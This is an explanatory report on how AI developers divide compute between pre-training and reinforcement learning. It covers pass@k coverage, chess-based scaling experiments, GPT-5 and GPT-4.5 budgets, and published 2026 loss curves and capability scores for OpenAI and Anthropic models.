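Suppose two models are given the same two problems, each with one good answer. The first model gives each good answer a probability of 1%. The second gives one a probability of 50% and the other 0.02%. The average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities is about 4.6 for both models. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the first model has a 47% chance of finding each good answer. The second is almost certain to find the 50% answer but has only about a 1% chance of finding the other, so there will rarely be a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward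 on that problem.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), cited by Qu (2026) in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models with higher scores after SFT could end up worse after identical reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and loss on held-out examples predicted the final result better than those scores did.

Clay and colleagues tested the principle by changing the starting probability of their film quotation. Qwen3 8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward did not change that. After SFT had increased the probability to 43%, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 100%.

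### Three starting points

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can do on the task, and measures this in two ways. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of tries. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each necessary step when told which step to take. Qu scores coverage by the weakest step, so a model that performs three steps with 95%, 90% and 20% accuracy has a coverage of 20%.

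| Situation | Separate steps | Complete solutions | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification | Reliable | Fairly common | Ordinary reinforcement learning, mainly raising pass@1 |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Examples of combinations, easier problems first, or partial credit |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing | Rare or absent | More mid-training, SFT or distillation |

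On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied a composition-limited task. Both can be right.

Qu tested the idea on strings of five digits with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48215 gives 82154, and applying G to the result gives 12154. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after GRPO.

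| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

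Knowing both operations was not enough for reinforcement learning to work on either Qwen model, but 100 examples of combining them made it effective. For Qwen2.5 with 300 such examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 from 53% to 97%. The model therefore solved many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, in addition to succeeding more often on those it had rarely solved.

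Gemma seems to be an exception because it learned without any examples of combinations, but a few successes on the training problems were apparently enough. It had failed every test problem in all 64 tries, yet Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. A developer who wants to predict whether reinforcement learning will work should therefore measure pass@k on the problems the model will train on. A score of zero on a small test is weak evidence that the training will fail.

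The experiments give much stronger evidence that full-solution support matters than that primitive coverage does. Models that had seen G only within combinations failed almost every test of G alone, yet they improved with reinforcement learning once they had a few complete successes. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the separate steps improves predictions. The models were also tiny, and the task had just two operations, whereas a real maths problem can have many solutions that divide into steps in different ways.

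When developers apply reinforcement learning may also matter. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied it to base models that had not finished pre-training. Qu reports that it improved reasoning even quite early in pre-training. SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to concentrate probability on answers the model already favoured, while reinforcement learning without SFT could raise both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k.

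Skipping SFT cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their maths experiments and saw no such widening. But their base models had finished pre-training. The one in their longest experiment could already solve 69% of new competition problems and 96% of MATH-500 within 256 tries. A model partway through pre-training can probably solve fewer problems, which leaves more for reinforcement learning to add.

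## How pre-training and reinforcement learning share a compute budget

If a developer with a fixed compute budget stops pre-training early, more compute is left for reinforcement learning, but the model is weaker when that stage begins. Finding the best stopping point takes many training runs that vary both stages, which would be far too expensive with a model as large as the leading ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on small chess-playing models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

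### The chess experiments

Chess has a small vocabulary, plenty of human games to learn from and a reliable way to check moves. Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a flag for special cases such as check. Their models needed only 81 different tokens, while a recent language model may have 100,000. Training followed the usual stages:

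1. In pre-training, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in games that people had played on the website Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.
2. For SFT, one of the pre-trained models wrote several possible continuations from each puzzle position. The researchers joined these into a reasoning trace and had the chess program Stockfish pick the best one as the answer. The models then learned to write the trace followed by the answer, so their reasoning consists entirely of chess moves.
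3. In reinforcement learning, the models practised on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the one correct solution, and 0 otherwise.

The model is rewarded only if every move is correct, so a model that gets each move of a three-move solution right half the time earns the reward on only one attempt in eight. To keep the puzzles out of the pre-training data, the researchers removed every game that passed through a puzzle position. They then ran reinforcement learning on 36 pre-trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

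### A law that joins the two stages

Shen and colleagues found that one formula describes all these runs fairly well:

R = f(L) + g × ( log₁₀ C_RL − 20 )

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first try, L is its pre-training loss, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in FLOP. f(L) is the score the model would have after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and it rises as the loss falls. The slope, g, is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grows with the logarithms of pre-training tokens and parameters, with about twice as much weight on tokens. The straight line approximates the middle of Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, since most of the runs ended before their scores levelled off.

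In an example with invented coefficients, two copies of a model have had different amounts of pre-training. The early copy has f = 30% and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while the late copy has f = 40% and gains 6.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Early copy | Late copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 FLOP | 20% | 28% |
| 10^19 FLOP | 25% | 34% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 30% | 40% |

The late copy starts ahead and improves faster. It scores 34% with 10^19 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and the early copy would need 10^20.8 FLOP, or 63 times as much, to reach the same score.

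In the real runs, pre-training loss predicted the models' ranking after reinforcement learning almost perfectly. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a large amount, where 1 is a perfect match. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens.

Loss predicted scores more accurately after reinforcement learning than just before it. An exponential function of the loss explained 98% of the variation in the fitted scores at 10^20 FLOP, but only 70% of the variation in scores right after SFT. A developer who picks a starting model by its SFT score could therefore pick the wrong one. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* gives a similar warning.

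Better pre-training also seems to raise the ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained for long enough to estimate a ceiling. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of the puzzles, and models with low pre-training loss had the highest.

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when they used the model's measured loss instead of a predicted one. When they left out all the runs with 680 million parameters and predicted them from the smaller models, the error was 4.8 points. Those runs used models only about 3.4 times the size of the largest remaining ones, so predictions for much larger models could be far off.

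### The best split

The researchers combined the law with a version of the Chinchilla formula refitted to chess, then scored over a million possible training recipes without running them. In the best recipes, reinforcement learning's share of compute rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. The actual runs show the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

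Shen and colleagues attribute the rise to diminishing returns from pre-training. A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose that, near the current budget, ten times the pre-training compute adds a points and ten times the reinforcement learning compute adds g points. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other leaves the score unchanged, which requires

a / C_pre = g / C_RL

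where C_pre is the pre-training compute. The share for reinforcement learning is therefore g / (a + g). With invented gains of 24 points for pre-training and 6 for reinforcement learning, the share is 6/30, or 20%. If a larger budget cuts the pre-training gain to 15.5 points, it rises to 28%.

The exact share matters less than these figures suggest. In the first case, using 30% of compute for reinforcement learning instead of 20% would lose about 0.3 points, though using only 5% would lose 1.8. The chess results also changed little near the best split.

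All of this applies to pass@1. Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 for the smallest of the four models, but barely changed it for the larger ones and sometimes lowered it slightly. Spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised pass@16 by more. The best split depends on how people will use the model. There is reason to favour pre-training when they can test many answers automatically, as with computer-checked proofs, and reinforcement learning when they need one good answer.

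### What happened to the moves

In chess, Shen and colleagues could also calculate the probability a model gives to each legal move, averaged over 128 reasoning traces. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three after SFT, and reinforcement learning made it more probable. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved.

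In one of the hardest puzzles, the pre-trained model assigned about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the correct move was the most likely, though another wrong move still had a sizeable probability.

The researchers also tested the idea behind Karan and Du's power sampling, that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the probabilities a model already has. For a model with 50 million parameters, they raised the SFT model's move probabilities to the single power that brought them closest to those after reinforcement learning. The best power, 1.35, removed only 17% of the difference. Fitting a separate power for each position removed a median of 49%. Sharpening therefore explains a large part of the change in many positions, but its share varies widely and it leaves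 much of the change unexplained.

This is good evidence against uniform sharpening. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities, because a move with a 4% probability would almost certainly turn up at least once in 128 tries. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of finding all three in one try is 0.0064%, and 128 tries would produce a solution less than 1% of the time. Raising the probability of each move could make such a puzzle solvable in practice for the first time.

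After reinforcement learning, the models' reasoning traces had changed less than their choice of moves. The models considered more and better alternatives but didn't look further ahead.

Some of the improvement may also be recovery from a poor SFT stage. Training on reasoning traces gave lower pass@1 than training on the moves alone. SFT also ran without a planned adjustment to how the models handle token positions in longer texts. Applying the adjustment improved the SFT results, especially for small models. With a better SFT stage, reinforcement learning might have had less to add, and its best share of the compute budget might have been smaller.

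### From chess to language

To see whether the pattern holds for text, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into the run and gave each the same SFT and reinforcement learning on maths problems. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those with more pre-training improved faster.

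The test supports the form of the law but doesn't give the best split of compute for language, because the researchers used only one model size and did not search for the best split. The training text was also unusually close to the task. A general model trains on text about many subjects, so its average loss may predict less accurately how well it will learn mathematics.

The difference in scale is the larger obstacle. The chess study fitted budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, while Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. A model trained with a tenth of that would still have used 10,000 times the chess study's largest budget. Shen and colleagues say that their numbers are not predictions for language models, and that reinforcement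 learning's rising share of compute may change differently at larger scale.

Chess also leaves out much of what pre-training gives a language model, including factual knowledge and fluency. In the published recipes, reinforcement learning adds little factual knowledge, so a developer of a general assistant would probably want to give it a smaller share of compute than one who cared only about puzzles.

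### Adding mid-training

Mid-training uses the same compute budget. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning at a fixed budget. The experiments used models with 100 million parameters and computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so the researchers knew exactly how many operations each problem required. A model got credit only if every step and the final answer were correct.

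The researchers first trained all the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then spent an extra compute budget on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using mid-training, reinforcement learning or a mixture of the two. They counted each token in a reinforcement learning attempt as 5/3 of a mid-training token because it requires 10 computing operations per parameter instead of 6.

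The best split depended on the length of the problems. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving reinforcement learning 20% of the extra budget produced the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which did not appear at any stage of training, 80% worked better. Even on these longer problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

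This experiment kept pre-training fixed, so it can't show how long pre-training should last. It may also overstate the benefit of mid-training, which used complete worked solutions to the same kind of problem used in reinforcement learning. For the hardest real problems, a developer may be able to check answers but have few worked solutions to train on.

In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the same reinforcement learning could succeed or fail depending on a small part of the pre-training data. They described the problems in two settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Nearly all the pre-training problems used the first setting, and the few in the second were very simple. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to solve harder problems in it. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems with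 up to 20 operations. As with the coverage principle, a little pre-training on the right material can determine whether a much larger amount of reinforcement learning works.

The gains also depended on the difficulty of the practice problems. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems as well.

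In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied more stages at a larger scale, training over 100 language models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They found diminishing returns from both excessive pre-training and excessive post-training. Shen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than the possibility that long pre-training makes a model harder to improve later: each extra pre-training token lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the score after reinforcement learning follows the loss, so that score also improves by less.

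### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI faced the same choice at much greater scale in 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used far more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It also cost far less, because post-training started from a small base.

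By the same estimate, the new methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Better post-training for the same $2 million would reduce the pre-training needed to $20 million, and the total from $202 million to $22 million. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, the new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

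The tenfold figure is rough because, as Epoch AI notes, it comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. A saving in mathematics or coding may not extend to general knowledge. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for Grok 4. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

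High returns from post-training don't explain why OpenAI didn't apply more of it to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training tasks, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about the ideal split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, because its own split reflects a deadline, but it is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning was getting too small a share before 2024.

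As Ord also argued, the advantage of putting compute into post-training shrinks as developers do more of it. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that post-training compute for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, whether the extra went to pre-training or reinforcement learning.

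### What developers actually spend

Few developers publish enough to calculate how they split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The table shows reinforcement learning's share of the combined total for the cases from earlier sections.

| Model | Share for reinforcement learning | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 1.6% | Compute figures from OpenAI |
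| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.6% | Khatri and colleagues' comparison |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters | 10%, counting only the longer run | GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | about 50% | A chart that xAI showed at launch |

DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI spent a smaller share of training compute on reinforcement learning than the chess results would suggest, and xAI apparently spent a larger share. These choices weren't necessarily bad, because the best share for a large language model is unknown and DeepSeek's R1-Zero was an experiment.

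The figures also mix units, and reinforcement learning takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. Chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating answers, which uses their arithmetic capacity less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning achieves much less. If pre-training achieved 25% and reinforcement learning 10%, a model that used 28% of its training FLOP on reinforcement learning would use about half of its chip time on it.

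For a developer who pays by the hour, the earlier rule for the best split applies to money instead of FLOP. If the best share for reinforcement learning is 28%, it should get 28% of the spending, which at those rates would buy only about 13% of the FLOP. Shen and colleagues measured FLOP because time and cost depend on the hardware and software, but their shares would overstate how much of the FLOP in a real budget should go to reinforcement learning.

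Final training runs are also only a small part of what AI companies spend on research and development. Denain and Wu base this finding on documents from the stock market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
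| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% without its video models. The companies spent the rest on things like experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If reinforcement learning took 28% of the compute for OpenAI's final runs, that portion would be less than 3% of the company's research compute spending. The experiments behind those runs cost far more, and could divide compute very differently between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

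Total budgets have grown quickly since then. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both figures include spending on more than research.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, as one of three ways for the public to follow AI development. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, which could make it useful in an agreement to slow development, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). For one week in July, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its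 research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Both figures classify compute by purpose, so a company could move half its training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without changing either.

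## What the loss curves and capability scores of leading models show

Most experiments that separate the stages of training use small or open models. Until 22 November 2026, outsiders could see the leading closed models' test scores but not how well their base models predicted text. That day, OpenAI's Pachocki published his company's losses since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's losses, along with capability scores for both companies' models.

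### The two curves

OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code held out from training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the unreleased model.

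The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these last two figures and most of Anthropic's. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and an internal model had 0.225 in November 2026. Each company used its own test data, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean it predicts text better than GPT. METR also warns against comparing the two series directly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

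Kaplan's capability scores use the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores, though the two were close for models released up to early 2025.

### Equal loss, different scores

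The table shows models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.6 is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
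| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the AECI, so better next-token prediction explains hardly any of that gain. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower than o3 on the AECI.

GPT-4.5 also gives a rough estimate of how much the AECI score rises as loss falls. Like GPT-4o, it was not a reasoning model. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its AECI score was 10 points higher, or about one point for every 0.0028 of loss. At that rate, matching o3 through pre-training alone would have required a loss of about 0.842, which is 0.062 below GPT-4o's. OpenAI's loss was then falling by about 0.022 a year, so this would have taken nearly three years, whereas OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

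This estimate may still overstate the gains from pre-training, because OpenAI probably also improved its post-training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If half of the 10 points came from post-training, matching o3 would have required twice the fall in loss. The broad pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks, since o3 is 18 points ahead of GPT-4o on Epoch's index and GPT-4.5 is 9 ahead.

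The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones. Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points over 3.5 without a separate thinking mode. Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another 7.6 points.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is very likely right, but comparing these pairs of models can't show how much of the gap reinforcement learning explains. The reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and Ord found that most of Claude 3.7's gain over its predecessor disappeared when he compared the two at equal length. The developers may also have changed the SFT examples, the preference data or the tools available to the model.

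Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal base models either. OpenAI measured loss only on code, so a base model that had improved at mathematics or science might show little change. The result also depends on when the developer measures loss. Loss usually drops as the learning rate falls towards the end of pre-training, so a copy of the model saved before this drop looks weaker than the finished base model.

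The doubt about whether the models share a base doesn't apply to some open models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same base model, and Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7. Alibaba's July 2025 versions of its largest Qwen3 model scored 144.8 with thinking and 139.0 without. These gaps of about 6 points are well below the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, perhaps because OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning or also made other changes. Both open comparisons still combine the effects of training and longer answers.

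### How fast the index has risen

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. A second Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that the best score from any model began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

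The 8-point difference between the two rates reflects more than reinforcement learning. Reasoning models have also benefited from better base models, especially in 2026, and models without reasoning also improved through post-training, as Claude 3.6 did. The trend for models without reasoning stops at GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when the best new models were already reasoning models, so it can't show how fast they would have improved since.

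Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. They scored 126 and 153 on Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, and scored 138 and 159. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

This is a fair reading of the finished models, but it may understate the value of pre-training research. A developer that finds a more efficient way to pre-train can lower the loss or reach the same loss with less compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If better pre-training methods made the base model cheaper, some of the money for reinforcement learning came from savings that a loss curve doesn't show.

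### One speed-up at each laboratory?

METR estimates that progress on the AECI became 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that this was not a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, so the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace.

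Epoch's public scores fit this account of Anthropic. The company's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then rose 22 points a year, reaching 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 by June 2026.

nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. METR thinks AI's growing contribution to research probably caused much of Anthropic's. But few people thought coding agents had caused OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when the agents were much weaker, so a single explanation for both has some appeal.

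Reinforcement learning does not fully explain the later acceleration in Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index. Anthropic's first reasoning model, released in February 2025, raised its best score by more than 7 points, but that score rose by only 5 points in the next seven months. If reinforcement learning caused the later acceleration, Anthropic must have greatly expanded or improved its use of the method well after first adopting it. Anthropic's pre-training also improved, and its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's scores should therefore have risen faster even if its reinforcement learning had stayed the same.

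dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, proposes a mixture. Mythos was a larger family of models than the earlier Opus, and a single jump when it arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the AECI data well. In that case, part of what METR measured as faster progress was the one-off benefit of a bigger model.

Outsiders are unlikely to settle this with the public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers saw several plausible interpretations.

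### Loss falls faster in 2026

OpenAI's pre-training began to improve quickly again in 2026. Cotra and colleagues fitted the company's losses with two straight lines that meet in February. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it isn't responsible for the steeper line. Techkoll reports that with other ways of fitting the trend, the recent fall is between 4 and 10 times as fast.

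Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies the opposite, since the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily and methods stay the same. OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, improved its data and methods, or both. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of time, which would help distinguish these explanations.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips grew. It then solved the problem and applied everything at once in a model called Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. One or more larger runs could have followed within six months.

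The backlog explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026, though gw presents it as the leading hypothesis rather than as established fact. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly, whereas it could keep falling rapidly if AI systems are speeding up pre-training research. Less than a year of data has accumulated since the slope changed, which is too little to choose between the two explanations.

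There are also doubts about the measurements:

- **The sample.** OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data. The fewer the files, the more the results depend on what happens to be in them.
- **The tokenizer.** Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new one splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be equivalent to 0.96 on the new scale, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement instead of almost none. The early part of the curve would be steeper and the acceleration smaller.
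- **The subject.** More code in the training data would lower the loss on OpenAI's code without necessarily making the model better at other things. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix as one of the choices developers are still working out.
- **The dates.** Cotra and colleagues' chart uses release dates. If OpenAI shortened the delay between finishing a base model and releasing it, loss would appear to fall faster than it really did.

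Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. The tokenizer can't explain the fall from around 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in April to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 in November unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in between. The recent improvement is therefore probably real, but the factor of seven is much less certain because it also depends on how flat the curve was before.

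### Why the index did not speed up equally

If a better base model leads to a better finished model, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have some effect on capability scores. But Techkoll reports that METR found no change in trend in early 2026 on either Epoch's index or its own.

Capability has clearly not risen at a steady rate as loss has fallen. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141. At the earlier rate of one point per 0.0028, pre-training alone would have raised the AECI score by about 50 points. The score rose by 27, from 149 to 176.4, and post-training presumably contributed some of that. Either a given drop in loss on OpenAI's code had come to add fewer AECI points, or pre-training had contributed less to GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o than it seemed.

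In a research note of 5 December, METR staff offered a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use extra output tokens, and the balance between these two abilities has changed over time. Both indices let a model write at length, so better use of tokens can raise its score while the loss stays flat. METR considers such notes unfinished and less reviewed than its reports.

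The index could rise at the same rate even if the source of the gains changed. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year better base models add 2 points and better use of tokens adds 12. The next year, better base models add 10 points and better use of tokens adds 4. The index rises by 14 points in both years. On this account, reasoning training produced much of the gain in 2024 and 2025, and pre-training contributed a larger share in 2026.

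The explanation is plausible, but it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen because a laboratory that returns to pre-training has fewer staff and chips left for reinforcement learning. METR's note doesn't establish either.

### Claude improves on both measures

Loss and capability improved together in Anthropic's recent models. The table lists models from June to November 2026, from highest to lowest loss, with figures from 机器之心.

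| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| August internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| September internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Lower loss goes with a higher score in every case but one, the internal model from August. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, the score rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. But the gains still aren't proportional to the falls in loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1 with a loss 0.011 lower. The first gain must have come mainly from post-training or longer reasoning, while the second could have come from pre-training, post-training or both.

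The August internal model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower, possibly because Anthropic had done less post-training on it by then. If so, further post-training added roughly 3.6 points. The two may also have had different base models.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds this less clear than for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The result also depends on which models one includes. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and at a rate of 0.043 from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. Among released models, the fall since Mythos Preview was only about half as large. The published figures include no internal models for earlier years, so the faster rate partly reflects comparing unreleased models with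 released ones.

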